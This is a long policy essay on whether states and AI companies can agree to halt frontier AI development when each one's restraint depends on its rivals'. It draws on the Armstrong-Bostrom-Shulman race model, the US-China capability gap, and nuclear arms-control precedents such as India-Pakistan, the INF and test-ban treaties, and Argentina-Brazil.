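*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known model of this subject in AI, and it also finds that more contenders make matters worse. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level.

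A team gets 1 if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe. In the simplest version, where no team knows anybody's capability, not even its own, each of *n* teams chooses this level:

safety = μ ÷ (*n* × *e*), or 1 if that is higher than 1

When μ is 2 and enmity (*e*) is 1, two teams both choose complete safety. With three teams, safety falls to 0.67 and the chance of disaster is 33%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 60%. A team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, and it wins less often when there are more teams, but the speed it gains by cutting a corner stays the same. If enmity were 0.5, four teams would still choose complete safety and five would run a 20% risk of disaster.

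The model doesn't contradict Snidal, because the two concern different decisions. Snidal studied whether two states will sign a deal whose benefits go to them while other states watch. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied how careful competitors will be if nobody signs anything. A new contender can make two states more willing to trade with each other and also make all three more reckless in the race. Neither result covers the decision to renounce, in which states give something up and outsiders benefit.

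### Who is close to the frontier

Since 2023, every model at the frontier has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026, American government testers estimated that DeepSeek V4, then the strongest Chinese model they had assessed, was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

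In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to upset these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). But British and American government testers found that it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

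Other sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. A gap that small can still amount to months of progress. Stanford used a different scale from Epoch AI's, but on Epoch's scale, 2.7% of a score of 150 is about four points. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate four points would take about three and a half months.

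Measuring a lead in months can also mislead, because a follower may close the gap in time without closing it in capability. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, eight points would have taken seven months. The frontier must have been moving faster this year, at something like 24 points a year, so four months now covers about as much progress as seven months did before.

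It is also unclear which way the gap will move. In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called it "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*). Two months later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could widen to as much as nine months because of American export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying.

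The evidence on other countries is thinner and older. When the French company Mistral released Medium 3 in May 2025, the model scored about 135 on the Epoch index, compared with about 147 for OpenAI's o3, a gap equal to roughly ten months of progress. DeepSeek's R1, released four months before Medium 3, had scored 139. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models as both American and British, but Britain could not continue the work alone if the US government told Google to stop, because the parent company and much of the computing power are American. On this evidence, only the United States and China count as contenders today.

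### Open weights and copying

That could change quickly if a country could become a contender by downloading a model. Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, at the end of July. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the council's Chris McGuire said it was probably the best open-weight model in the world. Any government with enough computers can now run it, and no treaty can undo the release.

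Open weights add far fewer contenders than users, because a state that can run a downloaded model still needs chips, data centres and researchers to build the next one. They do spread much of AI's absolute value to countries that could never have developed it, and they let a weak state do more harm than before.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is another way to narrow gaps, but the copy may be uneven. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if American developers block answers about hacking, because the weaker model would then have few such answers to learn from. The blogger thezvi also thought K3 was "somewhat distilled" and likely to do better on benchmarks than in practical use.

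While the frontier moves, a follower always has a better model to distil. If the United States and China both stopped at a limit, a third state could still use distillation to approach that limit but would have to do its own research to pass it. The speed at which others have been catching up therefore overstates how quickly they would overtake two leaders that had stopped.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power used in training, and that a holdout of this kind then acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap. He thinks this would be a typical reason for a signatory to withdraw. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends that a country give four months' notice before leaving, which would let the signatories resume work in time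 to stay ahead. His figure assumes that they can't detect the holdout's chip purchases in advance. If they could track large purchases, they could respond earlier or stop the sale.

### Whether companies count

By one count there are far more than two contenders. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, contest the frontier, while dozens of firms in China build competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Zhipu out of Tsinghua University. The food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Usage reflects price as well as quality, so this doesn't show that Meituan is at the frontier, but it shows how easily a new firm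 can come close.

Gul sees China's large number of AI companies as a strength, since the country would stay near the frontier even if one or two failed badly. In a halt, that number would be a handicap, because Beijing would have to restrain dozens of companies, some of them unknown a year earlier, while Washington would have to restrain perhaps seven large ones. American inspectors would have more places to check, and Chinese officials could more easily miss a violation.

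Companies should be counted as contenders when estimating how recklessly people will race. Each firm that might finish first is a team in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Firms in the same country probably feel less enmity than hostile governments do, which reduces the risks they take. But the formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so ten firms with an enmity of 0.3 take the same risks as three teams with an enmity of 1.

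In an agreement between states, companies don't count as separate contenders if their government can make them stop. A promise from Washington covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together. Either government could struggle to stop its companies, since American ones can go to court and Chinese ones can come from anywhere in the economy. But if a company defied its government, the other side would treat that as cheating by a signatory.

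### Two states or many

For an agreement to stop, two-state reasoning fits late 2026 better. Snidal's reassurance mostly doesn't apply, because neither Washington nor Beijing has a third rival of similar weight to dilute its concern about the other. The lack of such a rival also reduces what each would lose by halting. If the United States gives China 90% of the weight when it measures its position, and every other country continues at full speed, the United States loses 20 + 80 × 0.1 = 28 from a joint halt with China. That is much closer to the 20 in the two-state table than to the 60 that each would lose if two of three equal contenders halted.

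Whether other countries need to join depends on how long the halt lasts. A country ten months behind would need at least ten months to reach a limit set at today's frontier, and probably longer with fewer chips and no better model to copy. A joint pause of a year might therefore not need any other countries to sign. Over five years, several countries with money and electricity could reach the limit, so a permanent renunciation would have to include them or stop them from buying the chips.

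A halt might also create contenders that threaten it. Today an ambitious researcher or investor has little reason to choose a country ten months behind the leaders. If the two leading countries closed their frontier programmes, that country would be the best place left to work, and it could hire people who had already built the most advanced systems.

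## When each state's restraint depends on another's

Governments often promise to hold back only if a particular rival does the same. These promises can form a chain, in which A holds back only if B does, and B only if C does. If C doesn't hold back, neither will B or A, even if A has no quarrel with C.

### Three states that wait for one another

Suppose there are three equal contenders, A, B and C, and position is measured against the average rival, as in the earlier calculation. A state loses 100 if it stops alone, 60 if one rival also stops and 20 if all three stop. Suppose also that A would accept a loss of up to 70 for the extra safety, while B and C would each accept up to 30.

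| State | Largest loss it accepts | Holds back only if |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 70 | at least one of the others does |
| **B** | 30 | both of the others do |
| **C** | 30 | both of the others do |

No state can stop first, because a state that stops alone loses 100. If all three stop on the same day, each loses 20, which all of them accept, so they only need a way to stop together.

Suppose they manage it, and C later leaves. B's loss rises from 20 to 60, so B leaves too. A would have stayed if B had, but alone it faces a loss of 100, so it also leaves.

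If A stopped alone and accepted the loss of 100, that would not start the chain either, because B and C would each still face a loss of 60, twice what they accept. But if C were willing to lose 60, C would follow A, and B would then join at a loss of 20. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made a similar point in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, another will riot if one person already has, a third if two have, and so on, so the whole crowd riots. If the person who needs one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, only one person riots. A small change in one government's attitude could likewise decide whether every state renounces frontier AI or none does.

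### Pakistan, India and China

The best-documented nuclear chain is in South Asia. Pakistan turned towards nuclear weapons after India defeated it in December 1971, and India's nuclear test of 1974 made the work more urgent, according to the physicist A. H. Nayyar (2008), in *A Pakistani Perspective on Nuclear Disarmament and Non-proliferation*. While it was still developing the bomb, Pakistan proposed that both countries hold back together:

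- In 1978 it proposed a joint declaration renouncing nuclear weapons, and a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia.
- In 1979 it proposed that the two countries join the Non-Proliferation Treaty simultaneously, inspect each other's nuclear sites and accept international safeguards on all of them.
- In 1987 it proposed a ban on nuclear tests, either between the two countries or across the region.

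India took up none of these. According to Nayyar, Pakistan generally offers to sign an agreement if India signs, and refuses to sign any that India refuses.

India did not want a bargain with Pakistan alone. In June 1979 the American ambassador asked Prime Minister Morarji Desai about a joint agreement not to develop or use nuclear weapons. Desai answered that he had already pledged this, and that if Pakistan did the same, the two pledges "would be as good as a ...", according to declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2010). He also said that if Pakistan tested a bomb he would act at once "to smash it". American officials had already concluded that China would have to join any talks, because its nuclear weapons had been a strong motive for India's programme.

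Pakistan repeated its offer of a joint renunciation at the United Nations in June 1988. India's representative called the proposals "propaganda ploys" meant to distract from Pakistan's secret weapons programme, and said that non-proliferation was a global problem that two countries could not settle. Rajya Sabha's *Pakistan's proposal for nuclear test ban treaty* (1988) records a minister's report of this to India's upper house that August. In May 1995 Foreign Minister Pranab Mukherjee told the same house that India would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty "in its present form", and that real non-proliferation required the five recognised nuclear powers to eliminate their weapons. In that debate, held two days after China tested a bomb and recorded in Rajya Sabha's *Need of Having a National Consensus for India's Nuclear Policy* (1995), one member said that India needed parity with China,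 not Pakistan.

The treaty could not satisfy India because it recognises as nuclear powers only countries that tested a bomb before 1967, a group that includes China but not India. China joined in March 1992 (Hossain 1996, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) an India-Pakistan Comparative Perspective*) but could keep its weapons. China has long said that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first, since their arsenals are far larger. Pakistan was therefore waiting for India, India for China and the other nuclear powers, and China for the United States and Russia.

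One remedy was to bring more of these countries into the same negotiation. In June 1991, Pakistani Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif proposed a five-power conference on a nuclear-free zone, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *South Asian Arms Race Heats Up*. India rejected the proposal.

In May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices, and its prime minister told President Clinton that China and Pakistan were the reasons. Pakistan tested its own later that month. Parliament of Australia's *The Pakistani nuclear tests* (1999) reports that Pakistan's ambassador told the Conference on Disarmament on 2 June that India's tests had obliged Pakistan to respond. Pakistan then offered to join the nuclear test-ban treaty together with India, and renewed the offer in 2016. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan offers India bilateral arrangement on non-testing of nuclear weapons* reports that the first offer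 drew no favourable response.

### The end of the INF Treaty

An outsider can also weaken an existing agreement between two states. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The treaty did not bind China, but this mattered little while China had few accurate missiles of this kind.

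In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member. In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty and build the missiles it banned unless Russia and China both agreed to stop. China refused to join because it would have given up most of its missile force, and the other two very little.

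In its formal notice of February 2019, the United States gave a different reason, that Russia had deployed a forbidden missile. Russia denied this, and the treaty ended that August. The Russian missile was probably the main cause, because Washington had been complaining about it for years and its European allies agreed. But China's growing force gave American officials a reason not to try hard to save the treaty. For AI, this suggests that two leaders could safely halt without a third country today and find the same halt much more dangerous in a few years.

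### Lists of required states

When each state's restraint depends on another's, a treaty can let them commit together by taking effect only when all the states that matter have joined. Each can then sign without fear of being the only one bound. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, cannot take effect until 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026). The list covers the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors.

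Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. By the end of August 2026, 179 states had ratified it, but nine of the 44 had not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing America's failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

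The list gives every state on it a veto. India objected to being named and tried to block the treaty in 1996, after Britain, China and Russia had insisted that India be included. That gave Pakistan an easy reason not to sign, and other states had similar reasons to hold back. A joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now urges the nine to take "individual initiatives", in effect asking each not to wait for the others.

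The nine states whose ratification the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still needs have little reason to wait for one another. A state that has already signed takes on very little more by ratifying early, because the full ban would bind it only once the other eight had ratified too. So fear of being bound alone can't explain why they hold back. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, mainly over doubts about detecting secret tests and keeping old American warheads reliable, and those doubts would have remained even if China had already ratified.

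The treaty has still done some good. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, and the treaty's monitoring network already works. This restraint is not legally binding, though, and late last year the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

### How many states are enough

A treaty can take effect once a certain number of states have joined, rather than requiring particular states to join. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created the Latin American nuclear-free zone, instead let a state waive the conditions for taking effect for itself.

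The economist Scott Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asked how many states such an agreement could keep as members. In his model, joining is voluntary and members act for their joint benefit. In one of his examples, each state that cooperates loses 4 but adds 3 to every state's payoff, including its own. If five states cooperate, each gets 5 × 3 − 4 = 11. A state that stays out while the other four cooperate gets 4 × 3 = 12.

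If the fifth state stayed out, the other four could not credibly threaten to give up, because they would each get 4 × 3 − 4 = 8 by carrying on and nothing by stopping. A fourth state can then leave for the same reason, followed by a third. The last two stay because if either left, the other would get 3 − 4 = −1 by cooperating alone and would give up. The agreement therefore has only two members, although all five states would be better off if everyone joined.

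Barrett concluded that agreements among many countries can be self-enforcing only when the total gain from cooperation is small. When the gain is large, the members are unwilling to abandon the agreement to punish a deserter. He also noted that most treaties have more members than the minimum they require. He suggested that in those cases the minimum mainly helps states coordinate and does little to deter them from staying out.

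A holdout in AI harms the members more than one in Barrett's example, because it pulls ahead of them, and this makes their threat to resume racing more believable. As before, if each of three equal programmes does expected harm of *d*, a halt by all three beats a race when *d* is above 6.7, and a halt by only two beats a race for those two when *d* is above 30. If *d* is 20, the two would go back to racing if the third refused to join. The third state would then get 20 − 60 = −40 from the race, compared with 0 from the halt, so it should sign. A rule that the halt takes effect only once all three have joined therefore works here.

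If *d* is 40, the other two states would keep to the renunciation without the third. The third would get 100 − 40 = 60 by staying out and 0 by joining, so it stays out. As in Barrett's model, the threat to abandon the agreement if one state stays out is weaker when the danger is worse. The members would then need some other pressure on the holdout, such as refusing to sell it chips. Barrett credits part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, to its restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out.

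### Small steps and ways out

Phased limits reduce what a state loses if another breaks its commitment. When C leaves the full halt, B loses another 40. If the three states introduce the halt in ten equal steps and C refuses one of them, B loses about another 4 before it notices and stops taking steps too. Phasing works only if each state can check that the others have taken one step before it takes the next. It is also weaker if most of AI's positional value lies in the last small advance, since a state could then keep every promise but the final one and still gain most of what cheating offers.

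A right to withdraw can make a state more willing to join an agreement, because it doesn't have to fear being bound while an outsider overtakes it. The test-ban treaty lets a member leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Finke proposes four months' notice for an AI agreement, which is shorter than the notice required by most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study.

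Finke recommends that the agreement last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions under which members could safely relax the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member that dislikes the terms would have less reason to leave early, because it could wait for the five years to end. But, as he acknowledges, developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the last year preparing to race.

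If no state outside the agreement could reach the frontier, he would leave out the right to withdraw, since governments have used such clauses in ways that others dispute. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended the withdrawal before it took effect, and announced it again in 2003. Many governments still do not accept that it has left.

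Even without the clause, a state might be able to leave. The general law of treaties sometimes lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks that a non-member's sudden chance to overtake the members could qualify. But if negotiators had spent months discussing that possibility, a government would find it hard to claim that nobody had foreseen it.

Notice periods can also speed up unravelling. Suppose C gives four months' notice. If B waits a month to see whether C means it before giving its own notice, B will still be bound for a month after C is free. B therefore gives notice within days, A does the same, and the agreement is over in four months, even if C was only thinking of leaving. A better rule would let the remaining members leave on the same day as C, however late they gave notice. They could then spend the four months trying to change C's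 mind.

### Washington, Beijing and everyone else

In AI, the conditions that governments and companies set for restraint depend on one another. Bessent ruled out a pause because he expected that China would not join. A commentary from China's state broadcaster said Washington should first prove that its rules bind American companies. Those companies want to slow down only if their competitors do, and they look to Washington to arrange it.

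A circle contains only two governments, so it is easier to deal with than India's chain. Congress could pass limits on American developers that took effect when the president certified that China had put matching limits on its own. Beijing could issue an order with the same condition, so neither country would have to go first. The difficulty is the word "first" in the Chinese commentary. If Beijing insists on seeing the American rules at work before it offers anything, and Washington insists on the reverse, no starting date can satisfy both.

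Other countries have good reason to wait for both leaders. A country far from the frontier gives up little by promising to stay away from it, but it also gains little while the two leaders keep developing frontier AI. If the leaders asked for such promises while keeping their own best systems, many countries would probably raise India's objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it privileged the states that had acquired nuclear weapons early. Pakistan's warning to the Security Council about "instruments of denial of technology" already comes close to this objection.

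### The companies' own chain

AI companies used to make some safety promises that did not depend on what their rivals did. Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. OpenAI had moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

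Kaplan's reasoning is the same as Bessent's. In November, critics organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the February decision in a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The decision also affects other firms. If OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do, a rival that loosens its rules gives OpenAI a reason to loosen its own, and restraint can collapse across firms that never signed an agreement.

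The companies can't easily move together, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

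A company may lawfully slow down by itself, but it could lose its place to competitors. It would lose much less if the others slowed down too, but companies that arrange this among themselves risk a lawsuit. The simplest solution is a law that binds all of them, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. But the companies' restraint would then depend on Washington's, and Washington says that its restraint depends on Beijing.

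### Conditions and excuses

A government can also name a condition because it expects nobody to meet it. "We will if they will" sounds more reasonable than "no", and the government gives up nothing as long as the other side refuses. The Federation of American Scientists suspected India of this, writing that India's preconditions for giving up its nuclear capability "are probably bottomless". It compared them to the position of American weapons laboratories, which had held that nuclear testing could end only when nuclear weapons were gone.

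Pakistan's offers are harder to judge. By November 1978 American officials knew that Pakistan was secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium. General Zia, its ruler, told the American ambassador in early 1979 that experts could visit any site they liked, but his foreign ministry then refused inspections, saying that India refused them too. That reason looks like an excuse, but the secret programme does not prove that the offers were insincere, since a state that will stop only if its rival stops has reason to keep building in the meantime.

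A state may sincerely offer to give up a weapon if its rival does, and later become unwilling to. In 2008, Nayyar doubted that Pakistan would still give up its nuclear weapons in a deal with India, because Pakistan also relied on them to offset India's much larger conventional forces. India could have tested Pakistan's offers in 1979 by accepting one, but it never did, so nobody knows whether Pakistan would have kept its word.

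A government that sets a real condition usually specifies who must do what, and what evidence would count. "If India signs" meets that standard better than a demand that the whole world disarm. The government also keeps the condition the same when the other side begins to meet it. The most useful test is whether the government will sign now, on terms that take effect only when the named rival joins. A sincere government risks very little by doing so, while one that was using its rival as an excuse has to find another reason not to sign.

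By that test, neither government has shown that its condition on AI is real. Bessent named a country and an action, but Washington has not offered any limit that would take effect if China accepted it, and Trump would still want to preserve American leadership even if China agreed to one. Congress could largely meet Beijing's demand about American companies, but Beijing has not said what limit it would accept in return.

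Either government could easily test the other by publishing a limit of this kind and inviting the other to sign. A refusal from Beijing would be more informative than one from Washington, because an American president who sincerely wanted a treaty would still need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate and could fail to get them for reasons unrelated to China.

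## How Argentina and Brazil gave up the nuclear option together

In the early 1980s Argentina and Brazil were both working on uranium enrichment in plants closed to foreign inspectors. A decade later neither had built a bomb, and each had agreed to let the other's inspectors in.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that splits easily. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can make bomb material by enriching it further. A country that masters the process therefore has the option of building a bomb, even if its government has never decided to.

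### Two programmes that outsiders could not inspect

Argentina set up its atomic energy commission in 1950, and Brazil tried hard to catch up. The Argentine ambassador Julio Carasales wrote in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* (1995) that the rivalry came less from fear of attack than from the need to keep up with a competitor. Both countries claimed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) board seat meant for the most advanced country in the region. The agency could not decide between them, so they took turns.

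Both governments stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought favoured the countries that already had the bomb. They accepted inspections of plants built with foreign help but not of plants they built themselves. Argentina used this to bargain with suppliers, as Carasales (1999) explains in *The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't*. It told them that if they refused to sell it equipment under IAEA inspection, it would develop the same technology without inspection.

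American pressure pushed both countries towards secrecy. In 1978 Congress restricted nuclear exports to countries that would not open all their plants to inspection. The Carter administration also held back enriched uranium for a reactor that Argentina was building in Peru. That year Argentina began a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. From 1979 Brazil ran a secret "parallel" programme, with separate army, navy and air force laboratories.

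American intelligence analysts warned in a September 1982 estimate that if Argentina or Brazil built a nuclear device, the other could rush to get its own, according to Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015).

### From a quarrel over dams to the presidents' visits

The two countries had a more urgent dispute in the 1970s. Brazil and Paraguay were building the huge Itaipu dam on the Paraná river, 17 kilometres upstream of the Argentine border, and Argentina objected. In 1974 Brazil's president ruled out nuclear talks until the dam dispute was settled, and in 1979 Argentina took the same position. The three countries reached an agreement on the dam that October.

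Nuclear cooperation followed within months. On 17 May 1980, during the first visit to Argentina by a Brazilian president since 1935, Generals Jorge Videla of Argentina and João Figueiredo of Brazil signed an accord on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The accord set no limits on either country's nuclear programme.

Much of the evidence about what officials were thinking comes from *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015), the transcript of a three-day meeting in Rio de Janeiro in 2012 where former diplomats and nuclear officials from both countries discussed declassified papers. The editors warn that the participants tended to remember a smoother process than the documents show. Both countries also cite their success to resist stricter international inspections, which gives their former officials a reason to present it favorably.

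In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium, after telling Brazil's president in a letter. The next spring a Brazilian diplomat, Roberto Abdenur, informally proposed that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina liked the idea, but Brazil's foreign ministry found no support for it at home and dropped it. In May 1985, according to the Wilson Center, Argentina proposed both the renunciation and a mutual inspection system, but Brazil declined.

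Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, at the end of November 1985, weeks after Argentina had recorded Brazilian military aircraft leaving their route to fly over Pilcaniyeu. They declared that their nuclear programmes were purely peaceful. Argentina wanted to include the words "bilateral safeguards", but Brazil offered a joint working group instead. Alfonsín also asked to see the Itaipu dam, to show that the old quarrel about it had ended.

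The working group met about every four months, and the presidents then began to open their most sensitive plants to each other:

- In July 1987 Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu with an entourage of about 100 people.
- In September 1987 Sarney sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín that Brazil could now enrich uranium, before announcing it to the public.
- In April 1988 Alfonsín toured the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant at Iperó, near São Paulo.
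- In November 1988 Sarney visited Argentina's unfinished plant at Ezeiza for extracting plutonium from used fuel.

These visits were not inspections, since a president walking past a row of machines can't tell how much uranium has gone through them. Carasales notes that none of the documents the two countries signed before 1989 mentioned inspection or control.

### The treaties of the 1990s

Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, who succeeded Alfonsín and Sarney, turned these gestures into law. On 28 November 1990, again at Foz do Iguaçu, they agreed to keep joint accounts of all their nuclear material and to negotiate inspections with the IAEA. On 18 July 1991, at Guadalajara in Mexico, the two countries signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons and set up an inspection agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

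They also gave up "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which some engineers had wanted to use to dig canals and harbours, because nobody could tell the devices from bombs. On 13 December 1991 the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement that opened every nuclear plant in both countries to international inspection.

That left the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Unusually, it would bind a state only when every state in the region had joined, outside powers had accepted its protocols, and members had made inspection agreements with the IAEA. But any state could waive these conditions for itself, and most did. Brazil ratified in 1968 without waiving them, so the treaty did not bind it. Chile later did the same. Argentina signed but did not ratify, and Cuba did neither.

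Brazil's ratification therefore required it to give up nothing, and it could blame the delay on others. The waiver later let both countries join. In 1992 the members approved changes, sought by Argentina, Brazil and Chile, that moved special inspections from a small regional body to the IAEA. Argentina ratified and waived the conditions on 18 January 1994, and Brazil waived them on 30 May. Cuba did not ratify until 2002, so without the waiver both countries could have stayed outside for eight more years. The nuclear test-ban treaty, which has no such waiver, is still not in force.

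Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998. The gap exposed Argentina to little risk because Brazil had already accepted the same ban and similar inspections. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a former Brazilian nuclear negotiator, recalled that opponents asked why Brazil should join a treaty that would add so little. India and Pakistan tested bombs a few months before Brazil joined, and some Brazilians pointed out that nothing much had happened to them.

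### How the inspections work

Each plant records the uranium and plutonium it receives, uses and ships. The national authorities pass these accounts to ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The inspectors check the records by counting fuel, weighing containers and taking samples. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved material. The IAEA coordinates its work with ABACC but draws its own conclusions.

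In 2025 the system covered 75 facilities, with 98 inspectors, 45 surveillance cameras and 119 inspections, according to ABACC. That is about 1.6 inspections per facility. The inspectors were responsible for 4,780 "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that could be enough to make a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Much of the total is probably in used reactor fuel, which a bomb-maker would first have to process chemically.

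ABACC's work is mostly routine. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records a campaign to move used fuel from Brazil's Angra 2 reactor into storage and a full schedule of meetings with the IAEA and the national authorities. In August 2025 the agency trained 12 Brazilian inspectors on the surveillance systems in Argentine plants (ABACC, 2025). The committee that oversees the four-party agreement held its 24th meeting in Rio on 3 November 2026.

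When Brazil opened an industrial enrichment plant at Resende in the 2000s, it refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich the uranium, because it feared industrial espionage. The IAEA objected. But inspectors can check such a plant without seeing the centrifuges, by measuring the uranium that goes in and comes out and testing samples to see how enriched it is.

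The two governments built this system largely to convince other countries. Carasales writes that by 1990 officials on both sides had realised that friendly visits would not satisfy the rest of the world. ABACC has since become useful to the two countries themselves. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, describes Argentines who value it as their one chance to "peep into" Brazil's programme. He also cites a leaked American cable from 2009, in which Argentine officials said that if Brazil left ABACC or developed a bomb, Argentina would show its abilities with an advanced peaceful project, perhaps a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

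### What they gave up and what they kept

Argentina and Brazil gave up nuclear weapons, peaceful nuclear explosions and the right to keep nuclear plants secret, but kept their power reactors, research and enrichment technology. Argentina went on exporting research reactors, including one to Australia. Brazil kept its plan for a nuclear-powered submarine, which the Guadalajara treaty allows because it counts propulsion as a peaceful use.

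Spektor reported serious doubts in 2015 about whether Brazil could afford the submarine, but the navy has remained involved in uranium enrichment. In December 2025 its technology centre helped run a course on inspecting Brazilian enrichment plants for six inspectors from ABACC and six from the IAEA, according to ABACC (2025).

Argentina and Brazil kept nearly all the absolute value of nuclear technology, such as electricity, medical isotopes and exports, and renounced only the part whose value was mostly positional. A bomb would also have been expensive and brought sanctions, so it would probably have been a net loss in absolute terms.

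Suppose that a bomb has an absolute value *a* of −5 for each country, and that having one when the neighbour does not is worth *p* = 30. The formula used earlier for AI gives these results:

| | Neighbour builds | Neighbour renounces |
|---|---|---|
| **State builds** | −5 | 25 |
| **State renounces** | −30 | 0 |

Mutual renunciation is worth 5 more than a race, even without any shared danger, whereas in the basic AI table it is worth 20 less. Each country would still be tempted to cheat, because building alone is worth 25, so they would need inspections.

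Suppose that *p* is only 4. A country that builds alone gets −5 + 4 = −1, and a country that renounces while its neighbour builds gets −4. Renouncing is at least 1 better whatever the other country does, so neither would build a bomb and no bargain would be necessary. So matched restraint kept the two countries from building bombs only if the advantage over the neighbour was worth more than the bomb would cost.

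### Whether either country wanted a bomb

Most of the evidence suggests that Argentina and Brazil were not racing each other to build a bomb. Carasales, who was defending his own country, says that Argentina never had a weapons programme, and the documents mostly support him. In Brazil some officers wanted a bomb, but the navy, which won the contest for money and control, preferred submarines. Doyle reports in *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* that a 1998 workshop with officials from both countries concluded that their security worries about each other were "never overriding".

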